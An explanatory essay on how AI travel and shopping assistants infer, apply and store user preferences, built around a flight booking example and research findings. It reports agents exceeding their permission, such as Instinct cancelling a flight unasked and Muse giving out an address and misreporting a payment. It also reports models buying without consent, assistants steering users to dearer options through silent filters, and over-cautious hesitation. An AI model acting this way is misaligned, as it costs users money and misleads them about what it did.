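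The calculations above assume that the assistant compares the options. Language models often seem to skip that step. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether models change their approach when evidence about a preference changes. They distinguished three situations:

- **Established:** the user has stated the preference, and nothing contradicts it.
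- **Uncertain:** the evidence is partial or ambiguous.
- **Revised:** newer evidence has replaced the old preference.

One of their invented users likes savoury food. She later talks about trying bakeries in her area, which makes the preference doubtful, and finally reveals that she now likes sweet things.

An assistant can respond in five ways. It can act on the preference, ask for missing information, check that the preference still holds, offer several options without committing to one, or update its behaviour to fit new evidence. One study examined which of these responses people want. For each of 500 conversations in five languages, three annotators chose among replies that took different approaches.

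People chose the reply that acted on a preference 90.4% of the time when the preference was established, but only 8.5% of the time when it was uncertain. In the uncertain case, their other choices were split almost evenly between checking (28.4%), asking (27.0%) and offering options (26.6%), with 9.5% for updating. People clearly disliked an assistant that acted on doubtful evidence, but they had no strong favourite among the three most common alternatives. A developer therefore has some freedom to pick whichever is easiest, which for flights is usually a list of options.

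Dey and colleagues then used language models to generate 2,939 multi-session conversations between an assistant and 250 invented users. They planned in advance how each user's preferences would change, so they knew which situation applied at each turn. Eight models wrote replies, and a panel of language models classified each reply by its main approach.

| Situation | People who preferred acting on the preference | Model replies that mainly acted on it | Model replies that mainly asked |
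|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% | 7% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% | 18% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% | 21% |

The models adjusted, but far less than people wanted. Every model's most common approach in every situation was to act on the old preference, except that Opus 4.7 asked slightly more often than it acted after a revision (36% against 34%). In the revised cases in the third row, the assistant may have excellent evidence, but for a different preference, so that row shouldn't be read as having even weaker evidence than the second.

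The models could usually recognise an acceptable reply. Given four candidates, two of them acceptable, they chose an acceptable one 82.4% of the time in uncertain cases. When they wrote their own replies, only 36.9% were acceptable. Random choice would have scored 50% on the first test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap was much smaller for established preferences (90.3% against 83.1%). When the researchers told a model which approach to take, it did so on 95% of turns, so the difficulty was in choosing the approach.

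Dey and colleagues tried to fix this with prompt instructions that explained the approaches, gave examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. They also tried supplying an accurate history of the user's preferences, and generating five replies and keeping the best. None of these methods consistently helped in all three situations. The models often became more cautious in every situation and offered several options even when people wanted them to act. A developer who adds "Ask if you're unsure" to a flight assistant's instructions may therefore get an assistant that also hesitates when a user says "Nonstop only, please."

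Special training did better. On four small open models, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of acceptable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%, and adding a reward for matching the model's internal choice of approach to people's preferences raised it to 65.5%. The 95% figure suggests that a simpler remedy could be a separate step that compares the expected losses and tells the model whether to act, state its assumption or ask. That step would sometimes choose wrongly, whereas the researchers always supplied a correct approach.

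The results may not fully apply to the booking. Each reply was counted only under its dominant approach, although about nine in ten acted on the preference to some extent, often while also asking a question or offering options. A reply that lists N first and adds "or would you take a short stop?" might count as acting, even though it is a good response to "I hate layovers". The annotators also only read the replies and lost no money when an assistant guessed wrong, so they might have preferred questions more strongly with $300 at stake.

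"I hate layovers" is also hard to place in the three-part scheme. The user has stated her dislike and nothing contradicts it, so it seems established, but how much she would pay to avoid a layover is uncertain. An assistant that treats both as established could buy N with complete confidence and still be wrong. The eight models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, are also no longer the newest, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

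### The developers' published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance on how their models should interpret requests. OpenAI reissued its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover.

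Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new Model Spec with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under the new version, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and consider other evidence of what the person wants. If the instruction is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible meanings and, if necessary, ask or offer a safer alternative. For the Lisbon user, a list with N and S at the top would cover the main readings. A single purchase can't cover them all, so the assistant has to ask before buying.

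OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that replaces the person's judgement with the model's. The model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, such as that she might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

The assistant estimates a 0.79 probability that the user would accept S. Even if that forecast is good, buying S because of it would take the decision away from her. Telling her about the $210 saving helps her decide for herself.

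OpenAI's new Model Spec has a section on context, which covers earlier conversations, memories, files and tool results. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the section's main principles. A model should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. OpenAI's example is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. A preference inferred from context must also never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If the user says "Get me the cheapest", the assistant may not buy N on the basis of an inferred dislike of layovers.

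Stating an assumption can cause trouble if someone other than the user will read it. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes another case covered by the new rules, in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message mustn't reveal the pregnancy she mentioned in a separate conversation. Similarly, "I chose an aisle seat because of your bad knee" is a helpful note to the traveller but shouldn't appear on the itinerary she forwards to her employer.

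Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is less specific about procedure. Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. An assistant would be reading the user too literally if it sorted the flights by fare and put L first because she never formally asked it to avoid layovers, and too liberally if it bought N for $640 because she had complained. Askell and colleagues also reject "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" as a definition of helpfulness, and ask Claude to attend to people's deeper interests and intentions.

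They generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But they accept that rules make most sense when mistakes are serious enough for predictability to matter. A flight assistant could reasonably do both, using judgement to rank the flights and following a fixed rule to get approval before it pays.

Neither document shows how models behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

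Mowshowitz welcomes the discussion of letter and spirit, but argues that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations point the same way. A model or reader can't learn from such examples what OpenAI wants when considerations conflict. The bill-paying case seems open to this criticism. Changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, the payment may be hard to recover, and asking takes a few seconds, so the agent should check under almost any sensible rule.

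The Lisbon booking would be a harder case if the user had told the assistant to book today, then boarded a long flight without wifi, and every fare would rise by $100 before she landed. Waiting for her answer would then cost $105, including $5 for the question, while buying S at once would have an expected loss of $63. The expected-loss rule supports buying S. OpenAI's advice about expensive actions supports waiting, as does its warning about treating a forecast as the user's decision. But she told the assistant to book today, and she may be annoyed to land and find that it hasn't. A worked example like this would show developers how much weight OpenAI gives to her instruction and to the one-in-five chance that she won't board the Lisbon flight.

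## What goes wrong without confirmation, and how to prevent it

An assistant can cost the user money without buying anything, because it decides which flights she sees. Suppose it interprets "I hate layovers" as "nonstop only", filters out all other flights, and offers her a nonstop flight to Lisbon for $640. She accepts, but the assistant never asked her about the filter, and she doesn't know that a one-stop flight was available for $210 less.

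### Silent filters

A silent filter is one the assistant infers and applies without telling the user. She seldom notices it, because the results look complete. If she asked for a flight to Lisbon and got one, she could easily believe it was the only suitable flight. On a busier route, the filter might leave ten flights out of forty, which would still look like plenty. A booking website would at least show her a ticked box marked "Nonstop". A conversation has no such box, so to find a flight the filter removed, she would have to repeat the search somewhere else, which is the work she gave to the assistant.

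The developer may not notice either, since the log contains a search, a booking and no complaint. Often the only sign is a remark about the price, such as "I thought Lisbon was cheaper than that." Before replying, the assistant should check whether its own filters excluded cheaper options.

A wrong purchase is much easier to spot. If the assistant buys S for someone who refuses to change planes, she will see the stop in the confirmation email. Under the figures used for the expected-loss calculation, getting out of the ticket costs her $300. But buying S for everyone loses an average of $63 per user, while buying N for everyone loses $73. The loss from S falls entirely on the one user in five who needs a nonstop flight, and she will complain. If the assistant buys N, the other four overpay by $80 or $180 but are probably quite happy with their flight. A developer who fixed only what users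 complained about could therefore switch from S to N and increase the average loss.

The simplest prevention is to use a ranking penalty for anything the user didn't ask for, so that S stays on the list.

### The right attribute with the wrong scope

A user who hates layovers may only mind long ones, perhaps because they once spent nine hours in an airport. An assistant that removes every flight with a stop has found the right attribute, but it has also rejected flights with short layovers. This is a common form of over-constraint, which means applying a filter where the user meant a ranking penalty or nothing at all. It happens easily when the search has a field for the number of stops but none for their length.

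When the scope of a remark is unclear and the assistant has to use a filter, it should start with the narrowest reading that makes sense of the remark, because hiding too little is safer than hiding too much. If it hides only options with long stops, a user who hates all stops will see the ones with short stops and can object. If it also hides those, a user who minds only long stops sees nothing to object to.

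The confirmation should also state the scope of the constraint. A user would agree with "Avoiding layovers" whether she meant all layovers or only long ones. "Hiding all flights with a stop, even a short one" lets her correct the assistant if she objects only to long layovers.

### Several weak inferences together

People say a lot while they plan a trip. Suppose the user also mentions that the holiday is costing her a fortune and that she has a bad knee. The assistant draws a modest conclusion from each remark:

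- "I hate layovers": no stop longer than three hours, which removes L.
- "This holiday is costing me a fortune": no fare above $500, which removes N.
- "I have a bad knee": at least two hours to change planes, which removes S.

Each of the three conclusions is reasonable, but together they rule out every flight. If each has an independent 70% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

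An empty list at least shows that something has gone wrong. If she hadn't mentioned her knee, S would be the only flight left, and she would have no reason to suspect that there were others. *MACS* (2026) describes a shopping system that relaxes lower-priority constraints step by step when necessary. That would fix an empty list, but a developer also has to decide whether the system should relax constraints when one flight remains.

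Ranking penalties avoid the problem because they can't remove a flight, however many are applied. The assistant can also scale each penalty by its confidence, so that a $200 penalty with a 50% chance of being right counts as $100. It still has to avoid counting the same dislike twice. "I hate layovers" and "Airports exhaust me" may both be complaints about changing planes, and a full penalty for each would push S too far down in the ranking.

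### Misreadings that later steps build on

A wrong guess is easiest to correct before anything else depends on it. Suppose N lands early in the morning, so the assistant books a hotel with early check-in and a car from the airport. If the user then says that a short stop would have been fine, switching to S means changing the hotel and the car too, and she may decide that $210 isn't worth the trouble.

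The risk is greatest when an assistant stores a guess in the same form as a fact. The system in *MACS* adds structured hints to a shopper's message before a language model reads it. For example, if the shopper writes "for my son", the system adds a note that the product is for school. That guess is reasonable for many sons, but if the son is a thirty-year-old film editor, every later step receives a requirement that the parent never stated.

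The agent prompt in *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for conversational shopping agents, requires a more careful record that separates confirmed requirements from unresolved uncertainties, and hard constraints from soft preferences. The agent must also track stale candidates, which are products it considered under assumptions that no longer hold. In the Lisbon booking, "nonstop only" would be an uncertainty, N would depend on it, and the hotel and the car would depend on N. When the user says that a short stop is fine, the assistant can find everything it needs to reconsider. It would be better still to settle whether stops are acceptable before booking the hotel.

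### Inferences that favour a dearer option

N is the most expensive of the three flights. If the company behind the assistant earns a percentage of each fare, it earns more when the assistant infers that the user will fly only nonstop. Even if nobody intends this, a developer who tunes an assistant to increase revenue may end up with one that treats every complaint about layovers as "nonstop only", because that interpretation sells more expensive tickets.

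The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in its research report *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that agents may steer people towards more profitable products that suit them less, and that personalisation could make the steering harder to see. In the Lisbon booking, for example, "I chose the nonstop because you hate layovers" is a good reason, and the user will probably find it considerate. So stating the inference doesn't protect her unless the assistant also shows her the $430 fare.

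One user can't detect this bias from one booking, but a developer can test for it by swapping the commissions on N and S and repeating the conversation. The order of the flights should stay the same. The developer can also compare how the assistant treats remarks that favor different flights. If it turns "I hate layovers" into a filter but ignores "Money's a bit tight", it is biased, even if each decision looks defensible by itself.

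Consumer law may require some disclosure. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The service should disclose how much of the market it has searched, any limitations in the results, how it ranks them and any links with suppliers. A nonstop filter that an assistant applies without telling the user looks very much like an undisclosed limitation. In the United States, the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says antitrust law may also constrain companies that charge sellers for a place in an agent's results or favour their own goods.

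### What to write beside the results

The assistant should show the inferred preference beside the results, say what it left out or moved down, let the user remove the inference in one step, and confirm before it pays. Here is a bad reply to the Lisbon user:

> Great news! I found a nonstop flight from Chicago to Lisbon for $640. Shall I book it?

And a better one:

> You said you hate layovers, so I've listed the nonstop flight first, at $640. A flight with one 90-minute stop saves $210, and one with a 9-hour stop saves $330. If layovers shouldn't count, you can say "ignore layovers" and I'll sort by price. I won't pay for anything until you've chosen.

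The bad reply asks for explicit confirmation, but only of the purchase. If she says yes, she has approved N without learning about the filter. The better reply repeats her words so she can see where the inference came from. It also gives the savings, because "Other flights are available" wouldn't tell her whether they were worth considering.

With forty flights, the assistant can't describe every flight it moved down, but it can run the search with and without the inferred preference and compare the top-ranked flights. If they are the same, the inference hasn't changed the recommendation, and a brief note is enough. If they differ, the assistant should mention the flight that ranks first without the preference. In the Lisbon booking, a penalty of $200 per stop puts N first and removing it puts S first, so the assistant can say, "One 90-minute stop saves $210."

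When a user removes an inferred constraint, the assistant should keep the rest of her search, so that she doesn't have to enter her dates again to get rid of a guess about layovers. The assistant also needs to record that she rejected the inference. "I hate layovers" is still in the conversation, and a language model that rereads the whole exchange before each reply may otherwise draw the same inference again.

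### What editing does to predictions

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested whether people can usefully correct a system's statements about their preferences. In one experiment, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch.

Each person made 20 choices, and a statistical model inferred preferences from them. The model described each option along ten dimensions, which a language model had found and named in advance. The dimensions for films included emotional depth, humour and action. The researchers assigned people at random to one of three groups:

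- One group only made choices.
- Another also saw three statements after each choice, saying what the model would infer from it, and could keep or remove each one.
- The last group saw similar statements and could change the strength of each preference. There were five levels: skip, not into, indifferent, like and love.

The researchers then compared predictions of choices the model hadn't seen, with and without people's corrections.

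| What people could do | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove a statement | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Choose among five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Keeping or removing statements gave the biggest gain on dilemmas but no gain on films. The five levels gave a smaller gain on both. For a flight assistant, this modestly supports letting users adjust an inference as well as delete it. A user who can only remove "You hate layovers" cannot say that she dislikes them a little. Three buttons would probably be enough: "Nonstop only", "Prefer nonstop" and "Don't mind stops".

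Corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices, so they suit a one-off booking, where the assistant may have only one remark and no choices.

In these experiments, a model restricted to named preference dimensions that people can read was more accurate than one using the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 points on films. It also at least matched a standard statistical method that picks the dimensions capturing the most variation.

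In all four comparisons, people preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even where removing statements about films had not improved the predictions. The accuracy figures come from settings that the researchers chose afterwards, while people rated profiles made with the original settings, so the two results don't describe exactly the same models. Still, a user's approval of "You prefer nonstop flights" is weak evidence that the assistant will now pick the right flight for her.

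The experiments also differ from the booking. The model made its inferences from choices rather than remarks, and nobody spent any money. People saw both options every time, so the experiments don't show whether a note beside the results would lead anyone to a flight that a filter had hidden.

### Confirming before paying

Even if the assistant interprets "I hate layovers" perfectly, it doesn't have permission to spend $640. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked fifteen people, two of them co-authors, to imagine they were shoppers with an AI agent. Each read a card with the shopper's history, the product information, the price and the return policy, then chose the most the agent could do on its own: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically.

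In the most favourable cases, the product suited the shopper, the information answered her main concern, the price was normal and she could return the product. In 37 of the 63 answers for such cases, participants still did not allow automatic purchase, and in 33 of those they chose "confirm first". Across all 270 cases, participants allowed automatic purchase more often for hotels (50%) than for clothes (25%), so the right default for flights may differ from both. The participants were also role-playing, but the result fits a survey of 25,590 people that the researchers cite, in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

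The researchers gave the same cases to sixteen models. Without guidance about the individual, the models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where a person had withheld permission. The models had been told that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions, which encouraged them to buy. They overstepped much less under more cautious instructions, but a developer who wants a convenient assistant might well write a prompt like the permissive one.

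When an otherwise suitable item cost 20% more than the shopper's stated limit, the models bought it only 0.4% of the time. Under the permissive instructions, though, they bought about as readily at 90% of the limit as at 12%. So if a Lisbon user says "Nothing over $700", the assistant probably wouldn't buy her a $900 ticket, but the limit wouldn't stop it from buying one for $640 when she would have preferred to pay $430.

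Shimizu and colleagues also tried a separate check before each purchase. A second, cheaper model checked whether the product information resolved the shopper's stated concern. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the shopper. This stopped every purchase that relied on missing or conflicting information. Under the most permissive instruction, it required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 under a rule of always asking. The product information in the test was unusually tidy, and the researchers haven't tried the check in a real shop. It also wouldn't catch a misread remark, because it takes the user's concern as given. A flight assistant would need a further check of the booking against the user's own words, to see whether she ever said or approved "nonstop only".

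Practice seems to vary among agents already in use. In March 2026 *Agentic AI and consumers* described early shopping agents as taking simple actions with the user's confirmation. By September, users of newer agents were reporting actions they hadn't approved:

- Instinct is an assistant that people text and connect to their credit cards. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays a user's post that it cancelled his flight when he had asked only about the cancellation terms. Another user reported a $200 fee for a restaurant booking that he hadn't authorised.
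- Muse is Meta's personal agent. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes a man who used it to sell something online. It agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, and he didn't realise that anyone was coming.
- Muse also made two bookings for one hotel stay, according to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Information. It had told the journalist who was testing it that the payment had failed, when in fact it had gone through. Hotel staff cancelled one of the rooms, which saved the journalist a further $408 plus taxes.

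These individual accounts are mostly second-hand and don't show how often such errors happen. The causes are also uncertain. Instinct may have taken a question about terms as an indirect request to cancel, or triggered the cancellation while looking for the terms. When Sood wrote, it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones the seller had already given. General permission to handle a sale doesn't mean the seller has approved a particular visitor on a particular day. In the Instinct cases and the address case, asking for confirmation immediately before acting would have helped, whatever the cause. In the hotel case, the agent also needed to check with the hotel before reporting that the payment had failed.

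The last question before payment should state what the assistant is about to buy and what it assumed: "Pay $640 for the nonstop flight? The one with a 90-minute stop is still $430." A transaction record is useful but doesn't replace this question. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each participant saw, for use in disputes. Those records don't help when an agent buys something the user never approved.

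### Cancelling a wrong ticket

US airline rules give the user some time to undo a mistake. As of 9 July 2026, the eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*, a section of the federal regulations, required airlines to either hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment or let the customer cancel it without penalty for at least 24 hours after booking. This applies only to reservations made a week or more before departure. An amendment published on 2 July 2026 left this requirement in place.

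The airline chooses which of the two it offers. If it chooses cancellation, it must offer a full refund in the original form of payment, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013). A customer who then switches to another flight can still owe the difference in fare. The duty falls on airlines, so an assistant that books through a travel agency should check the agency's own terms.

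Nearly all airlines choose free cancellation, but Going's *24 Hour Cancellation Policy* lists Qatar Airways and Turkish Airlines among the few that offer a hold instead. Once the customer pays one of these airlines, its ordinary cancellation fees apply. An assistant that pays immediately therefore takes away the 24 hours the user had to decide. It should place the hold, send her the details and wait for her answer.

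The rule also helps the user who boards a long flight just before every fare rises by $100. If the assistant buys S and she reads the message within 24 hours, she can cancel S for free after she lands, and at worst she has to buy N at the higher fare. Her expected loss falls from $63 to about $21.

None of this helps with a silent filter. A user who bought N because she never saw S has no reason to cancel.

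### Errors in automated transactions

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes the act's section on errors as letting users reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. The state laws are worded more narrowly. In Illinois, where the Lisbon trip starts, the Illinois General Assembly's *Effect of change or error* covers an error "made by the individual" while dealing with another person's electronic agent.

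Suppose a user buying from an airline's chatbot types "2 tickets" when she means one, and the chatbot charges her without letting her review the order. Her case fits well under the rule that lets people undo mistaken electronic transactions. The Michigan Legislature's *Change or error in transmission of electronic record* requires that the electronic agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. The Colorado Revised Statutes add that she must not have used or benefited from what she bought, and that a contract can't take away her right to undo the transaction.

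It is much less clear that the section covers a user whose own assistant misreads "I hate layovers" and buys N. The user made no error, and the airline's website may well have shown the assistant a page for reviewing the order. If the assistant belongs to the seller, it is another person's agent, but the mistake is still the assistant's, not the user's. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the right more broadly, as letting people avoid transactions their agents made. Until courts settle the question, neither users nor developers should rely on that reading. Where the section doesn't apply, Colorado's version leaves the matter to the contract and to other law, including the law of mistake.

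### Who bears the loss

For now, the user often pays when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, compares an agent to someone you have lent your credit card to. If they buy the wrong thing, the bank still treats the payment as authorised. Most of the article rests on the views of one security company's chief executive, who advises giving an agent a separate account with a limited balance and turning on real-time alerts. The article names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

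In the UK, the seller has more to lose. The CMA tells businesses that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA's guidance applies to agents that businesses use to deal with customers, so it would cover a travel company's own booking assistant. If that assistant hid S from a user who had only complained about layovers, the company couldn't excuse itself by blaming the software supplier.

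## How long an inferred preference should last

Suppose the Lisbon trip was for work. The user took N, her employer paid, and the assistant has inferred that she would accept a fare about $200 higher to avoid a stop. It can drop that inference now, keep it until she is home, or make it a stored preference that it applies to later requests.

A few months later she asks for a cheap week in Lisbon, and the same three flights are on sale at the same fares. This time she is paying and has no meeting to miss, so she would give up only $50 to avoid a stop. If waiting costs her $20 an hour, the total cost is $510 for S, $540 for L and $640 for N. An assistant that still used the stored $200 would rank N first, and following its advice would leave her $130 worse off. If her time is also worth less to her on holiday, say $10 an hour, L is the best flight at $450, even with its nine-hour stop. She still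 hates layovers, and the assistant remembers her remark correctly, but avoiding one is worth less to her on this trip.

Storing the preference can save a question. If a question costs $5, as before, and a misfit costs $130, buying a ticket on the stored preference is better than asking only if the preference fits the new trip more than about 96% of the time. The threshold is much lower if the assistant only ranks a list, since she can still pick S.

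Keeping the inference for the trip is a good default, because the user will need a return flight, may have to move the date, and shouldn't have to explain about layovers each time. The memory system for AI agents described in *MindMemOS* (2026) treats some corrections similarly. If a correction applies only to the current task, the system doesn't save it as a lasting memory, though it may use the correction to delete an older memory of something one-off that shouldn't have been saved. If the user says she was only grumbling, the assistant should drop the inference at once.

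### What remembering saves

The best early evidence for storing preferences comes from the Adaptive Place Advisor, a spoken restaurant recommendation system described in *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations* (Thompson, Göker and Langley, 2011; first published in 2004). The system covered about 1,900 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area. It asked about cuisine, price, parking and so on until only a few restaurants were left, then suggested them one at a time.

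For each user, the program stored a weight for every attribute, a probability for every value of that attribute, and a count of how often the user had accepted each restaurant when the program suggested it. It scored a restaurant like this:

score = share of past suggestions accepted × sum over attributes of (weight × probability of the restaurant's value)

If cuisine has a weight of 0.4 and the probability that the user wants Italian is 0.35, an Italian restaurant gets 0.14 for its cuisine. The weights also determined which question came first.

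Thompson and colleagues chose not to update these numbers every time a user named a requirement, because people try out options while they search. When a user accepted a restaurant, the program slightly raised the weights and probabilities behind that choice. A rejection counted only against the restaurant itself. If nothing matched and the user agreed to drop a requirement, the program first strengthened its record of what the user had originally asked for. In the Lisbon booking, the program would keep a record that she wanted a nonstop flight, even if N had sold out and she had settled for S.

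In the experiment, 24 people used the system about 15 times each, mostly to choose somewhere they might really eat. Thirteen of them had the version that learned.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per conversation, with learning | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Exchanges per conversation, without learning | 7.6 | 10.3 |
| Seconds per conversation, with learning | 181 | 96 |
| Seconds per conversation, without learning | 132 | 152 |

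The two groups' trends differed significantly on both measures. Part of the gap arose because conversations in the group without learning unexpectedly got longer. Thompson and colleagues suggest that those users became less satisfied with the recommendations and explored more.

Remembering users' preferences saved time, but there is no clear sign that it led to better suggestions. The groups did not differ significantly in how often users accepted the first suggestion, or in their answers to a questionnaire. Thompson and colleagues recognised that some preferences hold only in certain situations, such as wanting valet parking only in San Francisco, but the program had no way to store them. It also discarded any restaurant whose score fell below a fixed threshold, so an old preference could remove restaurants from a new search without the user being told.

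### Same preference, different trip

The Place Advisor's users were always choosing a restaurant, so a preference from one evening had a fair chance of suiting the next. A general assistant handles much more varied requests. *Cupid* (2025) tests whether models can infer from earlier sessions which preference applies to a new request, using 756 histories in which a user's preferences depend on the context.

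*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests the decision to apply a preference separately from the ability to infer it. It gives models a preference that is still true, keeps the request the same, and varies only the situation. In one example, a user who finds food "not worth ordering" unless it numbs the mouth asks what to order at a noodle place. He is either eating alone or sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

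The test has 1,227 such pairs, covering 45 preferences. The situations differ in things such as who else is there, who the purchase is for, how much time or money is available, and how the user feels. Eight models took the test in two forms. The multiple-choice form offered the same four replies in both situations: one that followed the preference, one that departed from it and acknowledged doing so, one that departed from it without acknowledgment, and one that was off the subject. In the other form, the models wrote their own answers.

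| Model | Wrongly set aside, multiple choice | Wrongly applied, multiple choice | Applied in both situations, own answers | Both answers right, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% | 11.5% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 24.0% | 18.3% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.8% | 14.7% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.1% | 22.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
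| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.6% | 23.0% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 28.4% | 20.3% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24.9% | 57.4% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

When choosing among four replies, most models wrongly ignored a preference at least as often as they wrongly applied it, but when writing their own answers, they applied it almost regardless of the situation. For example, one user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that suggested the urn, but its own answer began "Skip the urn" and sent the user to another shop later. A flight assistant could make the same mistake by telling someone on a tight budget to wait until nonstop fares come down.

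Checking whether a memory is relevant to the request doesn't help much. A classifier given only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. "Hates layovers" is relevant to every flight search, including those where it should carry little weight. A stricter prompt stating that a preference can be true without applying raised GPT-6 Astra's share of pairs with two right answers from 17.9% to 26.8%. But in the multiple-choice form, it made seven of the eight models less likely to use the preference when they should have.

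These figures probably overstate the problem for a flight assistant that shows a list. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as one dish if the user is alone and another if he has company, but a list with N and S at the top does much the same and is often the best reply. The model that graded the written answers also counted implicit reliance on a preference as use. Half of the situations call for setting the preference aside, probably a far larger share than among an ordinary user's requests. Still, the results are a good reason not to give a model a list of preferences and rely on it to detect when a trip is an exception.

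### What a stored preference can leave out

Some stored preferences are about how the assistant should answer. If the user once said "Keep it short", an assistant might later reply, "Nonstop, $640. Book it?" This reply is short and true, but it leaves out the $430 flight.

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) measured what models leave out when users ask about 100 everyday decisions on matters like health, money and safety. Each scenario has two or three critical items, meaning information that could change the decision or protect the user. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and needs a warning about carbon monoxide. Five fairly cheap models answered with different notes about the user in memory, and an item counted as missing only if two judge models both marked it absent.

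Adding the note "Prefers short, simple answers" about the user raised the share of answers that missed a critical item for every model. The share rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78% and 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Most of the effect came from length. When the models and kinds of note were pooled, answers written with a note about the user missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than answers written without one, but only 3 points more often than other answers of the same length.

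The note also led models to make choices for users that depended on the users' priorities. When one user asked whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children, Gemini answered "Take the train" without setting out the trade-off. On 20 questions of this kind, Gemini did this 38% of the time and DeepSeek 33%. Without the note, they almost never did.

Cahyono also tested inferred preferences. In an unrelated chat, such as one about organising a garage, the user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. The models wrote their own notes and nearly always generalised the remark. GPT-6 Luna's note began, "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult". In later conversations, four of the five models missed critical items more often, by 5 to 14 points, but part of that increase came from having any earlier chat in memory. Compared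 with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek showed a clear increase, of 8 points. There is strong evidence that models overgeneralise, but the evidence that this harms later answers is fairly weak for inferred traits and much better for stated preferences.

The most effective remedy was a two-stage answer. The model first listed one to three things the user had to know, using the facts and the question but no notes about the user's personality or tastes. It then wrote a simplified answer that had to include those points. Cahyono compared this with a one-line instruction to leave out nothing important and to mention any omissions. In this test, memory described an anxious user who liked short answers, and the user also asked the model to keep the answer simple.

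| Answers missing a critical item | Facts only in memory | No remedy | One-line instruction | Two-stage answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Both remedies made nearly all the remaining gaps visible. The two-stage answer restored more of the missing content and reduced how often DeepSeek chose for the user from 60% to 15%, but it required one extra call to the model.

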